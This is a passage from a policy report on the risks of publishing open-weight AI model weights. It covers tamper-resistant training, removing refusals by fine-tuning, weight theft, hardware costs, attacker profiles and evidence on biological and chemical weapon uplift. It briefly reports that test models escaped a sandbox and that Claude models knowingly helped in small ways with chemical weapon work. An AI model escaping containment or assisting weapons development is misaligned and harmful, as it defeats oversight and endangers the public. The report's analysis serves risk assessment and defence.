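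Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the filtered models resisted thousands of steps of this training, each a small adjustment of the weights. In his talk, Casper said this was about a tenfold improvement over earlier methods that act on a finished model. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

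That is the best durability result so far, but it may not stop a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Getting suitable training material may be harder, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or scientific paper. Nobody had tested whether such a model is worse at finding the right paper than a model with that knowledge.

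A lighter version of filtering did not work for gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets in the model's pre-training data. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals of gpt-oss and of o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in this way, and found that the two did about equally well in biology. Most facts in the removed half were probably also in the half that remained. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filtering matter, and that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a narrow topic.

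### Tamper-resistant training

Other researchers have tried to make finished models forget dangerous knowledge, or to train them so that later fine-tuning fails. The inventors of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When others try to break these defences, the best ones last only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. In his talk, Casper put the usual limit lower, at "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best".

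The difference between these results is a good reason to distrust any durability claim that only a method's inventor has tested, including the claim about filtering. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes developers reluctant to use them.

### Models released with hacking ability removed

In late 2026 several Chinese companies began to reduce the hacking ability of their models before release. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's pre-training and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, but kept general coding skills. It published a comparison in which K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on the company's internal hacking benchmark and a similar model without these changes scored 90.5 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

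The filtering doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model still succeeded about four times out of five. It also did better than its predecessor, so the release probably increased the hacking ability available in open weights, though by less than it would have without the filtering. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability, which is a weaker promise than not extending the capability of models that people can download. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores.

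Tencent said it had limited Hy4's cybersecurity training to defensive content by filtering out material on exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. The article doesn't compare the model's scores with and without the filtering.

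In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson include Alibaba's recent models in the same trend. Alibaba's flagship Qwen4-Max is a different case because users cannot download and retrain it.

None of these reports gives the most important figure for an open-weight model, the amount of hostile fine-tuning needed to restore the missing ability. The results in biology may also not carry over to cybersecurity. A model needs little virology to be useful to most people, but skill in writing and repairing software overlaps heavily with skill in attacking it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cyber material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but that no current method could eliminate the risk.

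### Weak attempts and memorised answers

The accuracy of a worst-case test depends on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out the model's abilities. If attackers later try harder or have better tools, the test will have understated the danger. Most research on tampering covers only fine-tuning. But users can also merge a model with another, compress it or cut out parts of it, and Casper and colleagues note that each can weaken safeguards. Researchers had not yet studied how well tamper-resistant models withstand such attacks.

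A model can score above its real ability on a benchmark if it saw the questions in training or can look up the solutions. OpenAI's researchers blocked websites that contained solutions to their hacking challenges. For one of the biology tests, they asked scientists with doctorates to write out protocols they had used in the laboratory that could not be found online. Z.ai restricted the model's internet access and removed records of past changes to the software from its CyberGym tasks.

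Overstating an older model's ability can hide the risk of releasing a new one when a test compares the two. If an older open-weight model has memorised the answers and the new one has not, they may get similar scores even though the new one is much more capable. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the release adds little risk.

### Unpublished results

Outsiders can check for these errors only if developers publish their tests, and few do. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025, one from each organisation. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported a test of the model after hostile modification. Six of the ten mentioned filtering data for safety, some in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training.

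In October 2026 the California research firm SemiAnalysis published a broader count of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to the Reuters report *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, carried by The Indian Express, 31 of them (3.6 percent) had a published safety result for that specific model. Only nine had one by the day of launch.

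The 3.6 percent figure is easy to misread. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis counted 741 product models and 116 research models, listed different sizes and versions of a model separately, and did not credit a result for the main model to its variants. A company that releases many sizes therefore looks worse than one that releases few, and SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety. It also gave no comparable figure for American developers. Companies may have run tests that they did not publish. DeepSeek, for example, says that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but SemiAnalysis did not count general statements like that.

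Even the 3.6 percent figure overstates worst-case testing, because SemiAnalysis accepted results on toxic output, privacy and refusals, which a developer can get by testing the model as shipped. It found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities across cyberattack, biology and loss of control.

Some independent testing takes place in China. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute linked to the Chinese state, released safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies. CAICT has identified high risks in Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of its reported results are anonymous, so someone deciding whether to download a particular model cannot tell which of those results apply to it.

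## Who gains from open weights, compared with hosted access and theft

A worst-case test shows what a model could do for a capable attacker. To judge a release, a developer also has to ask which attackers could have got the same help by evading the controls on a hosted model or by stealing its weights. The answer differs between a lone extremist and an intelligence agency because they have very different amounts of money, skill and time.

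### Describing attackers

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, rates possible attackers on six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers. The money tiers are based on what past attackers spent, in 2026 dollars. The 2010 stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms cost at most $75. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve gas sarin.

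Separate ratings are useful because most attackers are strong in some ways and weak in others. One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised graduate researcher trained in microbiology, who works alone with access to a university laboratory, months of patience and less than $1,000. The other is a group of five criminals who have more money and more skill with AI, but know little about their targets and want results within a week. The two would score about the same on a single scale from weak to strong, but the researcher mostly needs help with planning, while the criminals need information about their targets.

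The attributes are more reliable than the tiers. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience of AI beyond ordinary consumer apps, but puts this person in the second skill tier, which is for people who run their own models. Zhang also puts the criminals, who rent their equipment, in a tier for attackers who own and control theirs. Both mistakes concern distinctions that help determine who can use downloaded weights.

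Publishing weights also makes Zhang's skill tiers less distinct. The fourth tier is for people who can change a model's weights, for example to remove its refusals. Once one of them uploads an altered copy, people in the lower tiers can use it too, and Hugging Face already hosts thousands of such copies. Zhang also includes no attribute for how much an attacker fears being identified, which is often the main reason to prefer a downloaded model to a hosted one.

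### What it takes to steal weights

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts in security and AI for its study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The study lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It also defines five security levels, based on which attackers each would probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it would probably stop | Examples |
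|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Skilled individual hackers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Famous hacking gangs, disgruntled employees, well-resourced terrorist organisations |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | A handful of operations by the most capable nations |

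RAND concluded that no developer could reach security level 5 in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed on how well security measures would stop amateurs and professional hackers, but they disagreed about states. Some thought that level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

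The group of attackers at level 3 is too broad for judging a release. RAND rated each method of theft by the group member best able to use it, so a terrorist organisation with no hackers gets the same rating as a famous hacking gang. In its September 2025 safety framework, which Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind separates them and considers the people who would gain most from AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons unlikely to be capable of theft at this level. That is reasonable for outsiders, but an employee who already has access to the weights needs much less hacking skill.

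It is hard to tell how well developers protect their weights in 2026. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, could only estimate their security level because nobody states it publicly. The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. Under RAND's benchmark for level 2, weights stay on servers, so a developer that allows this falls short of it.

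Two incidents in 2026 exposed weaknesses in developers' security, although neither was a known theft of weights. In April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that outsiders had got into Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, by guessing where it was located. According to Tom's Hardware, they used information from a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers. Despite the headline, the outsiders appear to have used the model without copying it, so Anthropic can still shut them out. In July, OpenAI admitted that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

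RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted it online as a torrent. In January 2024 Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Both leaks came through people with authorised access, so they are weak evidence of whether hackers could break into a developer's servers.

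No later theft of a leading model's weights appears to have become public. This is some evidence that criminals have not stolen any since, because they would probably try to sell or publish them. It is much weaker evidence about states, because many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

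RAND also expected the size of frontier models to make theft easier to notice and prevent, because a thief would have to move terabytes of data out of a data centre. But Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could compress the weights first.

### The cost of running a very large model

Anyone who has the weights still needs a machine that can run them. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre AI processor, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them could just hold the model. Renting ten at $2 an hour each would cost $20 an hour.

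The true cost is higher. Moonshot published K3 in a format that uses about half a byte per parameter, but users on the model's Hugging Face page worked out that the files total about 1.56 terabytes. This is larger than that rate implies, partly because the format also stores a scaling number for each small block of parameters. Holding the files in memory takes twelve H200s, at a total of $24 an hour, and leaves little memory for running the model.

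Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells computing power, puts the practical minimum at about 2 terabytes of memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, recommends two H200 machines. Each machine normally contains eight accelerators, so at $2 an hour per accelerator the cost is 16 × $2 = $32 an hour, or about $23,000 for a month of continuous use. Eight accelerators are enough only if they are newer ones with about twice the memory. The same arithmetic applies to K3.1 Pro, which is the same size.

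The $2 price is an assumption, and rental prices vary widely. At $4 per accelerator, two H200 machines would cost $64 an hour. A company serving many customers needs far more hardware. According to *Kimi K3* (Bunea, 2026), Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, which would cost $128 an hour at $2 each.

Memory is the main expense because all 2.8 trillion of K3's parameters have to stay in memory. K3 uses only about 104 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), but the set changes each time. DEV Community explains this for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, which has the same design. K2.6 takes up about 630 gigabytes in a similar format, so one machine with eight H200s can run it for about $16 an hour.

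Buying the hardware costs much more. Users on Moonshot's Hugging Face page estimated $1 million to $1.5 million for a standalone cluster, and at least $350,000 for used parts. One suggested linking sixteen small Nvidia DGX Spark computers for about $100,000, which would be slow but adequate for a few people, although the user had not yet got K3 running on one of these clusters. These estimates are informal, and the figures in a hardware guide that another user defended on the same page had to be corrected several times.

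At these prices, most lone individuals and small terrorist cells could not afford to buy the hardware for K3, but far more of them could rent it. For $1,000, someone could rent two H200 machines for 31 hours, enough for a good deal of planning or code. They would need some technical skill, and the cloud company would have their payment details, though it would not normally read what they asked the model.

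Third-party hosts remove the need for hardware and most of the need for skill. Thunder Compute, which rents out accelerators, reports that K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens from both Moonshot and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Ignoring input charges, renting a cluster at $32 an hour is cheaper only for a user who generates more than about 2.1 million tokens an hour. A person reading the answers would never need that many, so an individual who rents a cluster is paying mainly for privacy.

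Smaller models avoid most of these costs. Qwen3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters, so at half a byte each it would take up about 14 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming graphics card. But it is much weaker than K3.1 Pro. Cost is therefore a barrier mainly to people who need the strongest models, cannot pay a few dozen dollars an hour and do not trust a host.

### Five kinds of attacker

The table compares three ways of getting help from the same model. "Lone individual" means someone outside the developer, since an employee could do much more.

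| Attacker | Hosted access | Stolen weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | Useful, but with refusals and records | Almost out of reach | Private and unfiltered, though the largest models need renting |
| Criminal group | Works until the next ban | Possible for the best gangs | Reliable, and open to retraining |
| Terrorist group | Risks exposing the plot | Unlikely | Private, at a price most groups can pay |
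| Middling state | Patchy, because developers block some countries | Possible for a few | A strong model without the cost of training |
| Leading state | A useful supplement to its own models | Plausible if it is a priority | Saves the effort and risk of theft |

Publishing the weights changes access most for lone individuals. They could not steal the weights, and few could evade a hosted service's bans for long. They may also have time to learn how to run a model. Zhang reports that in 272 American terrorism cases whose timing researchers could establish, half the plots took more than about three months to prepare.

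Most lone attackers could use only part of the help a strong model offers, because they have no laboratory, accomplices or money. The graduate researcher in Zhang's example is more dangerous because they already have the training and the laboratory, and mainly lack someone who will discuss the plan without reporting it.

Criminal groups have the money to run large models and use them repeatedly, so account bans interrupt their work more than they prevent it. A downloaded model that no provider can withdraw is more useful to them than to someone planning a single attack. They can also fine-tune it on material such as stolen emails without showing that material to a provider. The best gangs might be able to steal weights from a developer whose security is below RAND's level 3, but they have little reason to try if they can download a model that is nearly as good.

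Open-weight models that are already available limit what each new release gives criminals. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reported Anthropic's finding that the open-weight GLM-5.3 has weak safeguards and produces harmful content easily. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, so its judgement needs independent confirmation. If Anthropic is right, the next open-weight model helps criminals only where it is better than GLM-5.3 at something they need.

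For terrorist groups, the main attraction of open weights is secrecy, because a hosted model's developer could report them and end the plot. Few groups have hackers who could steal weights instead. Renting machines to run the model continuously for a month would use up nearly half of a $50,000 budget, but a small group would need them for only a few hours at a time. A group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo could buy the hardware and pay specialists to retrain the model, but its members' ability to make a weapon would still depend on their practical laboratory skill.

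Middling states differ in their ability to steal models, and wealth alone does not explain the differences. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, so it may be able to steal models that richer countries could not. Most middling states cannot count on theft, and using a hosted model leaves them dependent on a foreign company that can ban them. Published weights let an intelligence service run a strong model on its own machines and use it on secret files. Even if the hardware costs $1.5 million, that is a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

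Publishing a model's weights probably adds most to the harm that moderately capable states and well-organised groups can do. They have the staff, money and equipment to act on the model's help, but most cannot train a comparable model or rely on stealing one. Lone individuals gain more access but can do less with it.

Leading states gain least from open weights, because they have strong models of their own and the best chance of stealing others. The United States would gain very little from a Chinese release that trails its own companies' models. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* argues that the danger of Chinese releases lies in spreading dangerous capabilities to non-state actors.

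China would gain more from an American release because it is short of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to Transformer. Ready-made weights would spare a Chinese company the training, though it would still need many chips to serve the model to millions of people. Stolen know-how would help less, because the company would still have to train a model, but it may be easier to steal than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation can pass some of it on.

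### If states will steal the weights anyway

Some defenders of open weights argue that publication changes little because hostile states will steal the weights of any important model. On this view, keeping the weights secret withholds the model only from people who obey the law. The laptops and RAND's view that level 5 security was out of reach both give this argument some support.

The strongest states may gain little from publication because they could steal the weights anyway, but this doesn't apply to everyone else. Suppose a state has a 60 percent chance of stealing a model's weights and, if it succeeds, a 10 percent chance of letting them spread. Everyone else then has a 6 percent chance of getting them this way. Publication raises the state's chance from 60 to 100 percent and everyone else's from 6 to 100. These figures are invented, but as long as thieves usually keep stolen weights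 to themselves, publication makes a much bigger difference to everyone else than to the state.

States have good reasons to keep stolen weights secret, because sharing them would reveal the theft, help the developer find the security weakness and give rivals the same advantage. But a state can lose control of its secrets. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, used a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and kept secret until an unknown group stole and published it.

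A leak also does less damage the later it happens. If open-weight models stay four to six months behind hosted ones, a stolen model that surfaces after a year adds little to what anyone can already download. Defenders of open weights can similarly argue that releasing a frontier model only makes its capabilities public some months before other developers would have published them. That argument is reasonable while other developers keep publishing models of similar ability, but it fails if they start holding back their most dangerous ones, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, though possibly for commercial reasons.

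Theft weakens the case for withholding weights when a developer guards them badly. If outsiders have a 30 percent chance of getting the weights through a leak, withholding them prevents, on average, only 70 percent of the harm those outsiders would cause if the weights were published. A developer that judges a model too dangerous to publish therefore has the same reason to protect it from theft, and keeping the weights on researchers' laptops is inconsistent with that judgement.

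## Biological and chemical weapons

Critics of open weights usually treat biological weapons as their strongest case, because a single release of a pathogen that spreads between people could kill millions. If publishing a model raised the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that killed 10 million people by one in 10,000, the expected toll would be 1,000 additional deaths a year. This would be true even though the model would cause no such pandemic in most centuries. Nobody has measured this increase in risk, and a few years without an attack provide almost no evidence of its size.

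The argument applies less well to chemical weapons. They do not reproduce, so the harm depends on how much an attacker can make and deliver. Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than a pandemic could. There is also less public evidence on chemistry. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly helped "in small ways" with chemical weapon development in some tests where they operated a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). This result is more about the models' willingness to help than their ability.

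Developers of hosted models put some of their strictest filters on biology. According to Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, Claude Fable 5 restricts a wide range of questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, and switches users to a weaker model even for simple ones. Someone who downloads a comparable model can run it without these filters.

### From a good answer to a working weapon

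An attacker needs knowledge, hands-on skill, materials and the intent to cause harm. A model that answers questions well directly supplies only knowledge, though it may also help someone learn a skill or find a supplier. Because an attacker needs all four, the chance of an attack depends on the chances of having each one, multiplied together.

Suppose a malicious novice has a 20 percent chance of working out a sound plan, a 5 percent chance of carrying it out in a laboratory and a 10 percent chance of getting the materials. The overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. A model that raises the chance of working out a sound plan to 80 percent quadruples the overall chance, but only to 0.4 percent.

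A trained scientist with a laboratory might start at 70, 50 and 50 percent, which multiply to 17.5 percent. If a model raises the first figure to 90 percent, the result is 22.5 percent. The relative gain is much smaller than the novice's, but the absolute gain is 5 percentage points instead of 0.3. These figures are invented, and the factors are not independent, since someone who understands the work also learns the skills faster. The example still shows why a finding about novices cannot settle the question for experts, who are far fewer but much closer to success.

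### Knowledge

AI models now do better than human experts on most written tests of biology. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well people and models solve practical laboratory problems. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a 2025 summary of the results, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts on the questions each had answered.

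In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's external biology filters switched off. The model scored 52.0 percent on the same test, more than any expert who had taken it. It also outscored every expert on three other written tests, except one person who had answered only two questions on one of them. These comparisons are rough because most experts answered only some of the questions.

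Three of SecureBio's biologists also spent about 22 hours talking with the model. When they gave it a research aim and a set of samples, it proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study. The model usually kept to general concepts and withheld practical detail on dangerous topics. SecureBio thought this would probably limit how much it could help novices, but that experienced people might still find it useful.

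As with other benchmarks, questions that resemble the training data can inflate these scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises testers to check that a model still performs as well when they control for such shortcuts.

The gpt-oss study found that open-weight models were already close to the best hosted ones on this kind of question in 2025. Zhang notes that on the study's test of practical laboratory knowledge, the best open-weight and hosted models came within five percentage points of the study's estimated score for human experts.

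There is much less evidence on the strongest open-weight models of 2026. No official biology evaluation of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4 appears to be public. The British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, but the title of their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), indicates that they looked at hacking. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a scientific reasoning test that includes some biology and chemistry, but the test consists of olympiad questions and open-ended research problems, not the practical troubleshooting that worries biosecurity specialists.

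Two independent tests provide a little of the missing evidence. SaferAI estimated that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was a few months behind leading hosted models in biology. Agarwal (2026), of the small firm Anzen Research, tested Kimi K3's knowledge of subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses as part of an audit. The results changed materially with the model's settings and the host's filters, so Agarwal advised against basing policy on any single score.

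Showing that open-weight models will discuss weapons is much easier than showing that their answers are useful. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a counter-terrorism centre at the US military academy West Point, reported early results from a benchmark that compares models' willingness and ability to help terrorists. Open-weight models altered to remove their refusals had almost no protections left. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reported that the company Mindgard got Kimi models to talk about biological weapons but did not establish whether the information would work.

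### Hands-on skill

The best evidence on whether AI helps people do physical laboratory work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off, which made the conditions closer to those of a downloaded model than ordinary hosted access would have.

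From June to August 2025 the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together simulated the process of making a virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
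|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the main measure could easily have arisen by chance. None of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant either, though the one for growing cells came close (P = 0.059). AI users did better on four of the five tasks, got further through the steps of each task, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

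So few people finished that Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI makes success less likely, to 2.62. They put the chance that the true effect is positive at about 86 percent.

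Participants' behaviour helps explain the small effect. The models often gave wrong details for the most technical task, and novices may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, probably because physical technique is easier to learn by watching someone. Heavy users of AI did no better at growing cells than light users. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less confident that the models were helping, while people in the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

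The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the low completion rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would require about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this trial had.

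The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. They warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

The trial also did not measure the effects of 2026 models, because its participants had models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added only for the last two weeks. Newer models can manage longer tasks, and newer biology tools make fewer errors when analysing sequences and writing laboratory instructions. People are also getting better at using AI. No similar laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

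Higher scores on written tests, however, are weak evidence that the next trial would turn out differently. The participants already had o3, which had outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and it helped them very little. A score ten points higher might not make up for a novice's inability to recognise a bad answer.

In its 2026 system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written planning exercises when they used AI, against 0.37 with the internet alone. Even the best plans had flaws that kept them from being fully workable. The exercises tested only planning, and nobody seems to have run a laboratory trial with trained biologists.

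### Materials and intent

Publishing a model's weights does not change how hard it is to buy equipment, biological material or made-to-order DNA. In its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, calls the gap between what AI can compute and what people can carry out in a laboratory "a significant constraint".

Governments can also tighten controls on materials without regulating models. DNA suppliers can check orders for dangerous sequences, and NTI describes a 2026 proposal in the US Congress as the first serious bipartisan legislation to make such checks mandatory. The checks work equally well whether the customer planned the order with a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook, so they appeal to defenders of open weights. They protect much less while they remain voluntary, because an attacker can look for a supplier that does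 not check.

Releasing a model's weights makes malicious intent harder to detect, though it does not create that intent. A developer that hosts its model can sometimes see signs of it in users' conversations. Anthropic observes that users who openly state a malicious aim are often unsophisticated, whereas capable ones present their work as ordinary research. Some scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

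Hosted filters are therefore best at stopping careless novices, who are also least able to turn an answer into a weapon. They are less reliable against experts with a plausible cover story. This weakens the critics' case somewhat, though even experts can reveal enough to be blocked, as the chikungunya researchers did when one of Anthropic's classifiers rejected a request for help with their grant application.

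### What developers report about their hosted models

According to Anthropic, its evaluations clearly showed that two of its 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. In September 2026 the company wrote that it could no longer give this assurance for its current models.

According to Zhang, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 extensively and in February could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic added that ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible" with existing tests.

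Anthropic now uses one threshold, CB-1, for help with making known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with making novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Releasing a model's weights can therefore be dangerous even if the model is below CB-2.

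SecureBio was similarly cautious about GPT-5.5. It could not say whether the model's refusals would withstand a highly motivated user, and it called the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning a critical concern. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of OpenAI's later model, including a version that does not refuse requests. That version is a better guide to what an open-weight equivalent could do.

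These judgements come from companies that sell hosted models and benefit when hosted access looks safer. But Anthropic's admission that its tests no longer give a clear answer does not make its own products look safer, and it is consistent with SecureBio's results.

If an open-weight model reaches the same level, its developer will face the same uncertainty with fewer options. Anthropic responded to its doubts by adding stronger filters to Fable 5 and keeping the model on sale. An open-weight developer can filter the training data or keep the weights private. Data filtering may not be enough. *The Open-Weight Problem* (Kim, 2026) reports that none of the defences tested in the *Deep Ignorance* study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it relevant documents.

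A developer who is willing to host a model when tests cannot rule out that it would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon should not automatically accept the same result for a model whose weights will be published. But forbidding release until tests prove a model safe would block every strong model, because no existing test can prove that. Decision-makers have to choose how much doubt to tolerate, weighing how much harm would follow if the model did prove dangerous, given that vaccines and treatments take time to reach people.

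### Why the lag in cyber does not carry over to biology

It is unclear when open-weight models will match Mythos 5 in biology, because nobody has properly measured how far they lag behind. The UK AI Security Institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind hosted ones in mid-2026, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, but it measured only hacking. Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* that CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind leading American models across several fields. If a lag of four to eight months applied to Mythos 5, which Anthropic announced in June 2026, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between October 2026 and February 2027. The date for biology could easily fall outside that range.

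Open-weight models could take longer to gain dangerous biological capabilities if their developers depend on distillation, which is training on another model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this dependence as a reason why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. A model distilled from a hosted model learns little about a subject if filters block the hosted model's outputs on it. Hosted developers filter biology heavily, so the same effect could hold back open-weight models there. The distillation explanation is The Decoder's hypothesis, and the institutes that tested K3 did not draw that conclusion.

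Other considerations suggest a shorter lag in biology. Much biological knowledge is in published papers that any developer can use for training, whereas hacking depends on long sequences of actions at a computer, an area where hosted models clearly lead. Moonshot also deliberately reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the Indian Express article *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* mentions no similar step for biology.

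Specialised biological models learn from DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and some of the leading ones have open weights. Developers sometimes filter dangerous material out of the training data, but Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes research showing that harmful knowledge may survive in the model and be recoverable. A general model that can operate these specialised models might be more useful to a biologist than its own test scores suggest.

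To measure the biology lag, testers would have to give the same biology tests to every leading hosted and open-weight model as it comes out, with refusals removed from both and the same software tools available. Some tests would have to stay unpublished so that no model could have trained on them. The testers could then use Epoch AI's method to calculate how many months pass before an open-weight model matches each hosted one.

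SecureBio has built much of what this would take. *Introducing SecureBio's 'Trends in Biology' AI Benchmarks Dashboard* describes a public dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies. It includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which SecureBio calculates the same way as Epoch's general index. The index would still have to correct for refusals, because a hosted model that declines to answer looks weaker than it is, which makes the lag seem shorter.

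Even a good series of test scores would measure only how far open-weight models lag in knowledge. To find out when these models start to help people in the laboratory, researchers would have to repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues with newer models and more participants, including some with training.

### If hands-on skill and materials remain the bottleneck

Sceptics argue that better answers matter little while attackers lack the skill and materials to act on them. They say critics are restricting a useful technology because of written tests that provide little evidence about real weapons. The Semafor columnist accepts that open-weight models carry real risks, but thinks Chinese ones do not yet seem capable of much damage.

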